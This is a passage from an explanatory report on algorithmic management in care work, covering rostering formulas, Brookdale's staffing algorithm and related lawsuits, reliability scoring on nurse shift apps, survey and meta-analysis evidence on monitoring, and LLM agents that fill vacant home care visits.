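Waiting is a large part of the problem because clients want help at the same times of day, when they get up, at lunch, in the evening and at bedtime. When councils employed home care workers directly, many had fixed hours. One company manager recalled that a council worker might be busy from eight until noon or two, then have nothing to do until four, and still get paid. She said that at her own company, which mostly used zero-hours contracts, "obviously there's no down time", but workers on those contracts still had quiet hours and were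 not paid for them.

The cost formula above also leaves out these gaps. If travel is equal, it gives the same score to a roster in which a worker finishes by one o'clock as to one that leaves her sitting in her car from eleven until four. Adding a term for waiting minutes would fix this. A company that pays for the gaps has an obvious reason to add one, but other companies would need a different reason to care about their workers' time, such as retaining staff.

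The councils' prices left companies little money to spare. One council capped the hourly charge at £14.20, and the lowest hourly wage at a company bidding for the work was £7.45. The remaining £6.75 had to cover travel, pensions, national insurance, coordinators, the office and the software. The company lost the contract, and its director called one winning bid of £12.20 unviable. In 2015 the employers' association calculated that a company needed £15.74 an hour to meet minimum labour standards, including paid travel, and found that almost 90% of UK councils paid less.

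The same council was also moving to paying by the minute. Under the older system, a worker might earn 30 minutes' pay for a 23-minute visit, which made up for a little of the unpaid travel. Electronic monitoring, Britain's counterpart to EVV, let the council pay for only the 23 minutes. Workers whose rosters left too little time between visits had previously been able to catch up, and win back some paid time, by cutting visits short. Moore and Hayes argue that monitoring removed this remedy but left the crammed roster as it was, though they do not present shortened visits as good for clients, who lost part of their visit. A packed round could even lower a worker's pay for the day, since each extra visit brought another unpaid journey and another chance of delay.

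Moore and Hayes chose the two councils for convenience and interviewed managers at only three companies there, so the study cannot show how common these arrangements were. Prices and minimum wages have also risen since. The study does show that other arrangements were possible. Moore and Hayes also looked at seven councils that had signed UNISON's Ethical Care Charter, which asks for better pay and conditions for home care workers. Only one of these councils paid companies by the minute, and a company there said it covered the difference itself to keep its staff.

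### Whether better rosters save time

Better routes could save a limited but useful amount of time. *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing* cites a 2014 study which found that home carers in Norway spent 22% of their time in vehicles. If better software cut that travel by a fifth, it would free about 20 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, which is less than a half-hour visit. Across a large company that adds up to a lot of care, provided the company does not use the time to schedule more visits than the workers can manage.

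Most research on these algorithms cannot show how much time companies save in practice. Researchers run a program on a company's past visits, or on randomly generated ones, and compare the resulting plan with another plan. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but actual savings also depend on accurate travel times and on disruptions, such as a client falling or a worker's car not starting. A convincing study of a rostering system would compare similar branches before and after they adopted it, and measure travel, unfilled visits and the number of different workers each client saw.

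The savings that Moore and Hayes report are a different kind of gain. One council said it had cut its spending on adult social care by 10% since it began paying only for care that workers delivered. The monitoring supplier, which had worked with 65 councils, reported that one county saved £1 million in the first year. Councils had been paying for more minutes than clients received, sometimes because a visit was shortened for a good reason, such as a client's daughter being there. Ending those payments saved public money but did not shorten workers' journeys or send clients workers they knew better.

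Companies selling newer software make broader promises. ICCR's *The 'Direct Care' Workforce*, a briefing for investors, describes a home care product that combines video cameras in the home with AI. Its seller says agencies can use it to allocate workers "based on actual need" and reduce burnout. That may be possible, but the claim is advertising and includes no explanation of how the company measured need or burnout.

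### Shift-matching apps

A roster assigns work to a company's existing employees, whereas shift-matching apps let hospitals and care companies post individual shifts for workers to sign up for. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford University that rates how online platforms treat workers, reports in its US ratings that a scheduling program on the healthcare apps approves workers for shifts and notifies both them and the hospital or care home. Workers clock in and out on the same app and are then paid through it.

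Apps for people who care for older clients take over more of the coordinator's job. According to Fairwork, they process workers' documents, reschedule shifts and prompt workers to ask clients a set of questions about their wellbeing. They also track a worker's GPS position and notify her if she is too far away to reach the next client on time. The alert might help a worker who has lost track of time, but if the roster allowed ten minutes for a twenty-minute drive, she gets a warning for the software's mistake. The company could set up the system to correct the next worker's travel time using the same GPS data.

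Fairwork describes AI as "eating the managers" and argues that on-demand nursing companies, which promise flexibility and higher pay, are eroding patient care and workers' social protections. But some workers value the flexibility. A nurse with young children may prefer choosing two shifts a week to having a manager assign her four, and ward managers with a sudden gap to fill would rather have an unfamiliar nurse than none.

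An app that checks a nurse's licence and fills the shift with the first qualified person who accepts has in effect set c to zero in the earlier formula. Unfamiliar workers do more harm to patients in dementia care or home care than on a ward, where other staff can show a new nurse where things are and the next shift will bring someone else anyway. A company could reduce this harm by offering each open shift first to people who have worked in that place before, which takes only a small change to the software.

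An app also moves some of the work of filling gaps from the coordinator to the workers. A coordinator who rings six people is paid for that time, but if sixty workers have to keep checking their phones for open shifts, they all do it unpaid and most get nothing for it. The order in which the app offers shifts then matters a great deal, and some companies base it on reliability scores. AI agents that ring workers to fill vacant visits make the calls a coordinator used to make. In some places, workers have a legal right to notice of their shifts, which limits how late a company can leave filling them.

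### Staffing a care home by formula

Residents of a care home live in one building, so routes hardly matter, but the company has to decide how many workers each shift needs. Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator of housing for older people in the United States, used a program called Service Alignment to do this. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from an April 2024 Washington Post investigation based on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees.

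Alterra Healthcare invented the system using stopwatch studies that timed workers on each task, according to McKnight's Senior Living's account of the Post's story. Brookdale assessed each resident to work out which tasks they needed help with. The program converted the tasks into minutes of care per shift, added up the minutes for the building and calculated how many workers were needed. For example, a building whose residents needed 1,350 minutes of care in a morning would need three workers if each could supply 450. Brookdale began introducing the program in all its buildings in 2013. Andrew Smith, a former chief executive, said the aim was to "make sure we don't overstaff".

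Managers of individual buildings repeatedly complained that the program gave them too few staff, and they thought it worked especially badly for residents with dementia. Helping a resident with dementia to shower can take two or three times as long as helping another resident, because the person may not recognise the worker and may refuse to undress, according to the Washington Post's reporting as described in Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024).

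Suppose ten residents are due a shower and the program allows 20 minutes for each, or 200 minutes in total. If five of them have dementia and take twice as long, the showers take 300 minutes. The workers have to find the other 100 minutes by rushing, skipping other tasks or leaving people unsupervised. The Post reported that residents went without showers, workers left rooms uncleaned and vulnerable people lacked supervision. The timings may also be out of date. ICCR's briefing quotes the Post's point that residents are growing frailer than earlier generations, so a task timed years ago may now take longer.

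Brookdale disputed the story. It said that Service Alignment dated from the early 2000s, helped local leaders identify best practices, and did not "dictate staffing maximums or determine care costs". The company said local leaders had discretion to adjust staffing to residents' needs, called the examples unrepresentative, and attributed the allegations largely to lawyers seeking fees. The head of Argentum, an industry association, accused the Post of relying on isolated events and said that most assisted living residents were satisfied with their care.

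The main dispute is whether managers really had that discretion. The Post reported that several managers who objected to the system quit or lost their jobs, and that Brookdale intervened at some buildings where the program recommended more staff. If so, managers were freer to go below the program's number than above it. But those accounts come largely from former employees and lawsuits, and Brookdale's version had some support in court.

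That support came in a case known as Stiner v. Brookdale, which residents of Brookdale's California buildings brought in 2017. Two of the residents' experts argued that the company had too few staff. Cristina Flores, a nurse with a doctorate in health policy, added up the time needed to deliver every service residents were due and compared it with the hours staff worked. She concluded that all six buildings she studied were chronically understaffed. Dale Schroyer, a systems engineer, ran more than 1.3 million computer simulations and tests of six buildings and reached a similar conclusion.

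Brookdale objected that Flores's arithmetic ignored how workers combine tasks and help several residents at once. The objection is reasonable and applies to any system that adds up minutes task by task. Managers had made a similar complaint about Service Alignment, but they thought it left out work, while Brookdale thought Flores had counted too much.

The judge, Haywood Gilliam, admitted both experts' evidence but refused in March 2023 to let the residents sue over staffing as one group. He found in *Eidler et al v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that the plaintiffs had not shown that the buildings were similarly staffed. The gaps Flores found varied widely, and Brookdale produced evidence that the directors of individual buildings kept discretion over staffing. This undercuts the idea that one formula set staffing levels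 everywhere, but the judge was not deciding whether the buildings had enough staff.

No trial settled that question. In 2024 a judge allowed three smaller groups, each from a single community, to go ahead. In October 2025 Gilliam approved a settlement in which Brookdale agreed to renovate several California buildings and update evacuation procedures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Gives Final Blessing to End Brookdale's Accessibility Suit* (2025).

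Investors also sued. Patricia Templin, a shareholder, alleged that directors and executives had breached their duties by relying on the algorithm to set staffing from head office. Brookdale denied this and settled in July 2025, agreeing to pay $1.9 million in lawyers' fees and reform its corporate governance (Bonvissuto, 2025, *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees*). The court papers did not specify the reforms. Another investor, Brian Davis, alleged more specifically that executives chasing financial targets had caused the company to understate the data that went into the algorithm. A judge stopped that case in January 2024 because the investors had not gone to the board first, so the court never tested the claim. If it were true, a better formula would not have helped, because the data would still have been understated.

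### Putting the formula in a court order

Other operators have faced the opposite complaint, that they assessed residents carefully and then ignored the results when setting staffing levels. In one lawsuit, residents accuse Chancellor Senior Management of using a formula to work out how many hours of care to bill for, but not how many staff to provide. Residents who sued Aegis Living alleged that it staffed to a fixed budget rather than to their needs, and Aegis settled two such suits in 2021 for $16.25 million. In a case against Sunrise Senior Living, evidence suggested that local staff had little discretion to vary care hours. An appeal court let the Sunrise residents sue as a group in August 2023, five months after Gilliam had refused to let residents do so in the Brookdale case.

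Some settlements have put a staffing formula into a court order. *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (Gordon and Vu, 2023), a guide for operators published by an industry association, describes one that a national company agreed to. The company's assessment software sets the minutes of care each resident needs each day. In any two-week period, care staff must work at least 20% more than the total minutes set for the previous two weeks. The extra 20% covers work the assessments leave out, such as writing notes and talking to colleagues and families. If 50 residents each need an hour a day, the total for two weeks is 700 hours, and the company must provide at least 840 hours over the next two weeks.

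This is clearly better than a formula that the company is free to ignore, because anyone with the assessments and the timesheets can check compliance. But the minutes still come from the company's own software, so if it allows 20 minutes for a shower that takes 40, the company has to provide only 24 minutes of staff time. The order also sets only a two-week total, so a company could meet it by putting plenty of staff on weekday mornings, when families and inspectors tend to visit, and leaving one worker on overnight.

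The lawyers Gordon and Vu suggest that operators should be able to show a link between assessments and staffing without telling residents that staffing precisely matches their needs. A second court order they describe requires a company to state in its contracts that it does not guarantee any resident a specific number of minutes of care. This makes the contract more honest, but it also gives residents weaker grounds to complain when they are left waiting for help, such as with a shower.

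Governments can also set a minimum staffing level that does not depend on a company's assessments of its residents. The US government tried this for nursing homes with a rule requiring 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day and a registered nurse on duty around the clock. A federal court struck the rule down in April 2025, according to law firm Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Strikes Down CMS Nursing Home Staffing Mandate*. Congress had required a registered nurse for only eight hours a day, and the court held that the agency could not replace that with a broader requirement. The court also objected that a single number for every home ignored the law's instruction to consider each home's residents. A fixed minimum does not adjust for how frail a home's residents are, but a company cannot lower it by recording that its residents need less help. The rule would not have covered assisted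 living buildings like Brookdale's, where states set the staffing requirements.

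## How performance is scored and what scoring does to workers

Staffing formulas treat a building's workers as interchangeable, but care companies and shift apps also use formulas to judge individual workers. The results can affect who gets the best shifts, who gets a warning and who loses access to work. Much of the data for these judgments is already in rosters and visit records.

### From a record to a consequence

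Someone at the company or its software supplier decides what counts toward a reliability score, such as late arrivals, unfinished tasks, cancelled shifts and poor client ratings. They also decide how heavily each one counts, how long it stays on the worker's record and what happens when the score drops below a certain level. These are management decisions, as are the weights in a rostering program.

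The simplest score is a percentage, such as the share of visits that started on time. Other companies use points. Clipboard Health, an American shift-matching app, gives each new user 100 points. It adds points for working shifts and clocking in on time, and deducts them for cancellations based on how much notice the nurse gives, according to Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site. A nurse who doesn't show up loses 85 points and may need weeks or months of shifts to earn them back, The 19th reported in 2023. Clipboard suspends an account for a week if its score falls below zero, and for a year after three suspensions in six months.

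A new nurse can therefore miss one shift and keep working, but a second no-show soon afterwards would drop her score from 15 points to −70 and freeze her account. The rule is harsh, but a nurse who reads the policy can work out in advance what will happen if she misses a shift, which is not possible on every app.

The mildest consequence of a low score is a delay in booking shifts. If workers with high scores can book open shifts a day early, the others choose from what is left. They may earn less that month, but they have no warning letter to dispute because their manager has not disciplined them.

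### Three late visits

A hypothetical home care worker makes eight visits a day, five days a week. On Wednesday one of her clients falls in his bathroom. She checks him for injuries, calls an ambulance and stays until it comes, which makes her late for her next three clients. She skips lunch and makes the rest of her visits on time.

Her score for the week is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. The company gives priority booking to workers who score at least 95%, so she misses it by one visit. By the time she sees the list of open shifts, the weekend ones she relies on are taken.

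The numbers are all correct, but the score omits the reasons for the late visits and counts a 20-minute wait the same as a two-hour one. She also gets no credit for staying with the man who fell, which was probably the most useful thing she did all week. A care coordinator who took her call that morning would know all this. An LLM agent that keeps notes on staff might record it too, or might record only that she runs late.

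Chance also affects scores, because 40 visits is a small sample. Suppose a worker is late for 3% of her visits in the long run, well within the company's limit, and each late visit is independent of the others. She will still have three or more late visits, and so fall below the threshold, in about one week in eight. A worker who is late for exactly 5% will fall below it in about one week in three. If the company scored the first worker over 400 visits instead, she would fall below it only about one time in a hundred. Weekly scoring gives managers more recent information, but it also penalizes many good workers for bad luck.

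A worker's score also falls when the roster allows too little time for driving. If a colleague has five clients in one block of flats, the difference between their percentages is mostly due to their rounds.

Some of this is easy to fix. The EVV records for Wednesday already show that the visit to the man who fell ran over. The company could measure lateness from the time a worker left her previous client, allowing for the drive, and the invented worker would then score 100%. This would need a safeguard against workers who overrun for no good reason. The company could also let the coordinator remove late visits that followed an emergency, but a busy coordinator might forget.

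### Working to the score

The worker now knows that waiting for an ambulance lowers her punctuality score. Next time she might ring for one, make the client comfortable on the floor and leave. She might also take five minutes off each of her quieter visits to build up spare time, or ask the office to give the client who keeps falling to somebody else. Each would raise her score and make the care worse.

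This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". A late visit was a fairly useful sign that something had gone wrong until the company began rewarding punctuality, after which a worker might be on time only because they had cut the previous visit short.

More measures help only up to a point. The company could track contact time to catch shortened visits, and completed tasks to catch visits in which little happened. But when a client with dementia refuses a wash, the worker must either leave the box empty, which lowers her score, or tick it anyway. If she persuades him with a long chat and a cup of tea, she may be late for the next client.

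*Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024) draws on interviews with American nurses and nursing assistants who find shifts through apps. It describes a nursing assistant who went to work at a hospital while ill with COVID-19 because she could not work out how to cancel without lowering her rating. Her attendance record stayed clean, but patients were exposed to the virus. One case does not show how often this happens, but any score that penalises sick leave gives workers the same reason to work while ill.

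Client ratings bring a different distortion, because workers may start to please clients rather than care for them. A worker who wants five stars has a reason to skip exercises that a physiotherapist prescribed but the client hates. A low rating also has more effect on workers with few clients. If a worker has ten ratings that average 4.8 out of 5 and a confused or angry client then gives her a 1, her average falls to 4.45, which is too low for a platform with a cut-off of 4.5.

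Ratings on other kinds of platform also reflect things workers cannot control. *Resilience through resistance*, an article on how platform workers respond to algorithmic control, mentions traffic, delays and customers who leave a low rating to avoid paying. It reports that 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on location-based platforms have had their accounts deactivated at some point, though not always because of ratings. These figures don't carry over directly to care, where clients usually see the same worker more than once and have more reason to be fair to her. Clients also have more reason to fear upsetting her, so some ratings will be too high.

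### How nurse shift apps rank and price workers

ShiftMed, another American app, computes a reliability score from how many shifts a worker completes, how early she cancels shifts she cannot work and whether she stays late. Wells and Ustek Spilda found that staying late can lower the score. A nurse may stay late because a patient is deteriorating, though the penalty would make sense as a way to limit overtime. Workers with high scores see new shifts earlier, while those with low scores can face temporary or permanent suspension. Workers also suspect that the app offers them lower pay, but the interviews cannot confirm this.

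ShiftKey, a competitor of ShiftMed, banned a nurse in Kentucky for a year after his reliability score fell below 85%. Context reports that he had worked more than 450 shifts and cancelled around 50 over two years, often because of illness. If these figures cover the same bookings, he kept about 90% of them, so the score must be something other than shifts worked divided by shifts booked, and he could not have predicted the ban by adding up his own shifts. The app may count recent or late cancellations more heavily.

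Hospitals do not face the same penalties as workers. Dana, a nurse in Missouri, told Wells and Ustek Spilda about working through CareRev, where a hospital can cancel her shift without paying her if it does so more than two hours before the start. She arranges childcare, then wakes at five in the morning to find out whether she has work. If she cancels at the last minute, her attendance rating falls and she may lose access to later shifts. An app could just as easily score hospitals on how often they cancel and show nurses the result.

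Some of these apps also set pay separately for each worker, so two nurses using the same app can earn different amounts for the same shift at the same hospital. ShiftKey and Clipboard let workers bid against each other, and the lowest bid wins. AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026), a follow-up by a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how this works for Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia. The app sometimes recommends a bid of $23.25 an hour and sometimes $25.58. If she bids too high, it labels her bid "Fair", and if she bids too many times, she has to accept the facility's default rate.

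Wells and Ustek Spilda suggest that apps may use personal information to set pay, such as the lowest rate a nurse has accepted before or how much debt she has. Fortune (2026) reports that the later study calls the result "surveillance wages". The interviews are good evidence of bidding and unequal pay, but much weaker evidence that apps use personal information to set that pay. Bidding would produce unequal pay even if the app had no information about the bidders. Only the companies' data could show whether a nurse with credit card debt gets lower offers than a colleague without any.

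The nursing assistants in the study reported earning an average of $22 an hour, compared with $18.33 for employed nursing assistants nationally, and the registered nurses reported $59, compared with $45.42. But that pay has to cover fees and the unpaid time they spend looking for shifts. By 2026 ShiftKey was charging Aisha $7.97 a shift for insurance and a "safety fee", and quick payment to a debit card would bring the total to $11.69. An eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour pays $186, so she would keep about $21.80 an hour before travel and tax. Another nursing assistant, who averaged $23 an hour, estimated that she took home roughly $13 after all her costs.

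The evidence on these apps is thinner than the number of publications suggests. The 2024 study, the AI Now Institute's follow-up and Fairwork's US ratings all draw on the same interviews with 29 workers, 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants, who used four apps. Fourteen of the 29 said they could not make a living from the apps alone, though some may not have wanted to. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda acknowledge that many nurses want more flexibility and control over their time.

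### Three kinds of care platform in Spain

Care platforms differ a good deal in how they judge workers. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo (2026), in *Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work*, mapped 34 platforms for care and domestic work and interviewed 22 women who between them had used 16 of the platforms. Sixteen of the women were born in Latin America. The researchers sorted the platforms into marketplaces, on-demand platforms and digital agencies.

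On a marketplace, workers post profiles, usually pay a subscription to contact families, and set their own prices and hours. Nobody manages them, but clients leave public reviews, which help determine how high a worker's profile appears in search results. One woman said having a poor score was "like being punished" because no work came. Another reported sexual harassment followed by retaliatory bad reviews. Marketplaces offered little help in such cases beyond moderating reviews by email.

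On-demand platforms assign short jobs themselves and take a commission. They use ratings more directly, because a worker with a poor rating may stop getting jobs. One platform ranks workers from bronze to diamond and charges those at the bottom more. A worker said it took up to €5 or €6 from each job when she was bronze, and that the app had suggested a rate of €9.50 an hour. If the commission came out of that rate, she could lose more than a quarter of her pay for a two-hour job. New workers therefore earn the least, before they have had much chance to prove themselves. Another woman stopped getting offers after she raised her price.

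Digital agencies work more like traditional employment agencies. They choose the worker, arrange a contract with the family and register her for social security. They don't use star ratings, but their staff pass references privately to new clients, and the worker may never see them. One agency removed a woman from its list of workers after a mix-up between two supervisors. Other workers valued the contract, although one found that the family expected her to work weekends that the contract did not include.

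The score is harder to blame for everything that goes wrong because the agencies had no public ratings, yet their workers still depended on opinions they could not check. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo acknowledge that families hired cleaners and carers on references long before apps, but argue that platforms intensify this by turning trust into a figure that affects a worker's access to jobs every day. A public score at least lets a worker see that her standing has fallen, which she needs to know before she can challenge it.

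The study's 22 interviews can show how each type of platform works but not how many workers each one harms. Many of the women looked after children or cleaned rather than caring for older people, and several worked without papers or contracts. Their situation differs greatly from that of an employed home care worker in England, whose reliability score may affect her hours but not her legal status. Some also valued the marketplaces. One woman without legal residence said the platform had helped her find work without an intermediary, although she thought it cared more about employers than about workers.

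### How common it is to punish by software

The largest comparison of employers is a survey of 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at workplaces with 20 or more people between June and August 2024. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to tracking workers' tone on the phone.

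The differences in evaluation are striking:

| Use of software | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool that evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% | not given |
| Leaderboards that other staff can see | half | 7% | not given |

According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap to differences in regulation. But the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a shorter summary of the survey, lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and staff as possible reasons why firms avoid the more consequential tools. The survey covered six countries at one moment, so it cannot separate these causes.

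The American figures may also be somewhat inflated. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses, and very few reported fewer than eight. American firms may buy large software packages with many functions, or American managers may be more likely to answer yes. The definition is also broad and includes software that only collects data. The gap between 67% and 4% is too large to come entirely from differences in how managers answer surveys. However, "sanction" could mean anything from an automatic warning to dismissal, and the survey does not show how often firms used the feature.

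None of these percentages is specific to care. The survey's minimum of 20 people excludes small care companies, and a shift app with thousands of self-employed nurses does not fit easily into a survey of workplaces. For European care companies, the survey is most useful as a warning that software written for American customers may come with built-in sanctions and leaderboards that someone has to decide to switch off.

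### Strain, stress and output

Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey looks at how monitoring is related to other parts of workers' lives. The survey used a random sample and included more than 36,600 interviews, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026). It covers 35 countries, but the analysis of algorithmic management includes only employees in the EU.

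Eurofound defines job strain as job demands that exceed the job's resources, such as autonomy and support from the organisation. Employees whose performance is monitored by a computer program report more strain. Among people in strained jobs, those monitored this way also report more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family life, and less engagement with their work. Strain and monitoring together are associated with worse outcomes than their separate associations would predict, although Eurofound describes this extra effect as small.

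Other kinds of algorithmic management did not show the same pattern. Automated task allocation neither worsened nor softened the effects of strain. Automated scheduling was associated with higher strain overall, but it seemed to soften the effects slightly for people in strained jobs. This softening was only marginally significant. On this evidence, a care company that automates its roster does not take the same risk as one that scores its workers.

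The survey cannot show that monitoring causes exhaustion. Respondents answered it only once, and employers may be more likely to install monitoring where work is already hurried and easy to count. Exhausted workers may also be more aware that software is monitoring them. A stronger study would follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced monitoring and compare them with similar workers whose employer did not.

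Some of the studies that Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined are of this stronger kind. Their paper is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research to get a more precise estimate. It covers 63 studies with 70 separate samples, and it expresses each result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

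| Outcome | Separate samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If a company monitored half its staff, about 54 in every 100 monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with about 46 in every 100 unmonitored workers. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that in roughly a quarter of settings, monitored workers would be no more stressed than others, or even less stressed.

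The result for performance matters more to employers, who usually monitor people to improve their work. Siegel and colleagues preregistered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance, as an earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus (2019) had found, but they found no improvement. Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or mistreating colleagues, was slightly more common under monitoring. Workers may behave worse because they see monitoring as a sign of distrust, but employers may also monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

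The evidence doesn't clearly show whether monitoring causes stress. In field studies of real workplaces, the correlation between the two was 0.16, but most of those studies did not assign monitoring at random. In laboratory studies, nearly all of them experiments and so better at showing cause, the correlation was 0.00. The laboratory result is not very reassuring, however, because the conditions can be so unlike those of a job. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from working for a month when your score decides whether you can pay the rent.

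Monitoring was associated with worse results when it included feedback to workers or performance targets. Its correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without, and its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. The correlation with satisfaction was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without, though the uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap considerably. These comparisons rest on fewer studies than the main results, but they matter for care because a reliability score with a threshold is both feedback and a target.

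Very little of this research is about care. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies have concentrated on call centres, where work is highly standardised, and half the studies in their analysis date from 2009 or earlier. They also excluded a group of studies that monitored how often hospital staff clean their hands, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour rather than a whole job. Counting hand-washes measures most of what a hospital wants from hand-washing, but punctuality is only a small part of what a client wants from a care visit. The call centre findings are probably a better guide to how stressful scoring is than to how it affects the quality of care.

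Research on platform workers does not settle the question either. *Developmental or evaluative?*, a study of how gig workers respond to algorithmic evaluation, describes earlier findings as mixed.

### Consistency and favouritism

The best argument for scoring is that managers are not always fair. A care coordinator may give the rounds with little travel to her friends, or remember one worker's late arrivals and forget another's. A worker who speaks little English may lose out because she does not chat with the office. If priority booking goes to everyone who scores above 95%, the coordinator cannot quietly give it to a favourite, and a worker who falls short knows by how much.

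In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used algorithmic management said it improved their decisions, mostly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. The OECD suggests that workers may also benefit from more consistent and objective decisions. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are managers' opinions about their own decisions, so they are weak evidence of fairness.

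Nearly two-thirds of the managers also had at least one concern about the tools. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, raised by 28%, while 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Consistent scoring does little to reassure a worker whose coordinator cannot explain why their score fell.

Consistent rules can also be unfair when workers' circumstances differ. The 95% threshold is the same for a worker with five clients in one block and one who drives between villages. To avoid this problem and keep the benefits, a company could compare workers only with others on similar rounds, use several months of data, and have a supervisor talk to any worker whose score drops before the lower score affects her shifts. That would take more of the supervisor's time, which the company may have bought the software to save.

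Workers could also help to choose the measures. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of their jobs. Three firms are too few to generalise from, and none of this evidence is about care. But home care workers would point out that a client's fall makes the next visit late, which a software designer might not think of.

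Better evidence on care itself may come from MAIJobCare, a research project on algorithmic management in long-term care that runs from 2025 to 2028. The project will study 15 companies in the UK, Sweden, Austria, Belgium and Spain, according to BRISPO, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. It plans to examine effects on staff retention, job quality and the quality of care, which most studies of scoring leave out. Fifteen case studies will be too few to measure an average effect, but they could show whether workers leave a client on the floor to get to the next visit on time.

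## AI agents that already manage staff

Some care companies have begun to use LLM agents for the work of coordinators and supervisors, while researchers are still measuring how scores affect workers. Nearly all the public information about these agents comes from the companies that sell or use them. The fullest public test of an agent in charge of employees took place in a small San Francisco shop, where mistakes did much less harm than they would in a client's home.

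### Cera's agents

In January 2026 the British home care company Cera announced that it was introducing almost 1,000 AI agents across a workforce of 10,000, according to Digital Health's *Cera launches AI agents to automate home care* (2026). The count is hard to interpret because a company can run many copies of one program. The agents that do managers' work were still in pilots at sites across the UK.

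Cera's AI Care Coordinator Agent organises cover when a worker drops out at short notice. Cera says it halves the time that office staff spend on calls and admin. The Field Care Supervisor Agent summarises clinical data to help reveal problems and trends, and Cera also plans to use it in supervisions, spot checks and quality reviews. The AI Retention Agent uses an algorithm to identify workers who seem likely to leave, then phones them. The call is meant to establish whether the worker should speak to Cera's wellbeing team, or would benefit from a development plan or a roster change.

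Software can't turn up unannounced and watch a worker, so the agent's part in spot checks is more likely to be choosing whom to check or writing up the result. If the agent sends supervisors mostly to workers with low scores, most of the faults they find will be among those workers, and the low scores will look justified.

Cera has also rolled out an agent called Ami, which conducts first interviews with job applicants. The company receives about 500,000 applications a year from carers and nurses. Interviewing each applicant for ten minutes would take more than 83,000 hours, roughly the annual work of 50 full-time interviewers. Applicants who would otherwise hear nothing for weeks may well prefer a prompt call from a machine. Cera, which now licenses Ami to other care organisations, says the agent has doubled recruitment volumes. That figure covers only hiring, and the gain is smaller if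 the new recruits leave just as quickly.

Lucy Kruyer, the registered manager of Cera's Colchester branch, said in the company's announcement that her team now had time to ring clients and chase doctors and district nurses instead of spending hours a day on tasks such as organising cover. Although she works for Cera, her account is specific and fits what coordinators are known to spend their mornings on.

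### Filling one visit

In this invented example, a home care worker reports sick at 6:10 a.m. Her first client, at 8:00, is a man who needs a hoist to get out of bed. The steps below show how an agent of this kind works. They follow *AI agents in home care*, a marketing page from AlayaCare, which sells software to home care agencies, but add some details.

AlayaCare's agent detects a staffing gap as soon as the absence appears in the system. If the worker reports the absence by voicemail or by texting a colleague, the agent does not act until a person or another program enters it in the system.

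The agent then filters the staff. Suppose the company has 40 workers and 12 are free at eight o'clock. Seven of the 12 have hoist training, and five of those seven could get there in time. Availability, training and travel time are hard constraints in an ordinary rostering program too, and checking them depends on up-to-date records. If a worker finished her hoist training on Friday and nobody has entered the certificate, the agent won't call her.

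The agent then ranks the five. AlayaCare says it finds the "best available caregiver", but the company still has to define "best", just as it has to choose how much weight its rostering software gives to familiar workers. AlayaCare's agents combine fixed rules with probabilistic decisions. If a language model did the ranking, the order could change between runs even when the facts were the same.

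The agent then contacts people. If it asks one worker at a time and gives each ten minutes to answer, the fifth worker's time runs out at 7:00, which leaves the coordinator an hour to find someone by other means. If it messages all five at once, it may have an answer in two minutes, but the visit goes to whoever replies first, regardless of ranking, and the agent wakes five people to fill one visit. A compromise would be to ask the two top-ranked workers first, then the rest.

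When a worker accepts an extra visit, the agent should check that it doesn't break a rule, such as a limit on her hours, and that nobody else has already accepted it. AlayaCare's agent then updates the schedule and sends notifications without office staff having to follow up. If it can't find anyone, it passes the problem to a person with details of what it has tried.

Finally, the agent logs what it did. A good log lets the coordinator explain to a client's daughter why an unfamiliar worker came. It also records every refusal, even though an off-duty worker who turns down three calls at dawn has done nothing wrong. What agents store about workers, and the errors they make in retrieving it, is a large separate subject.

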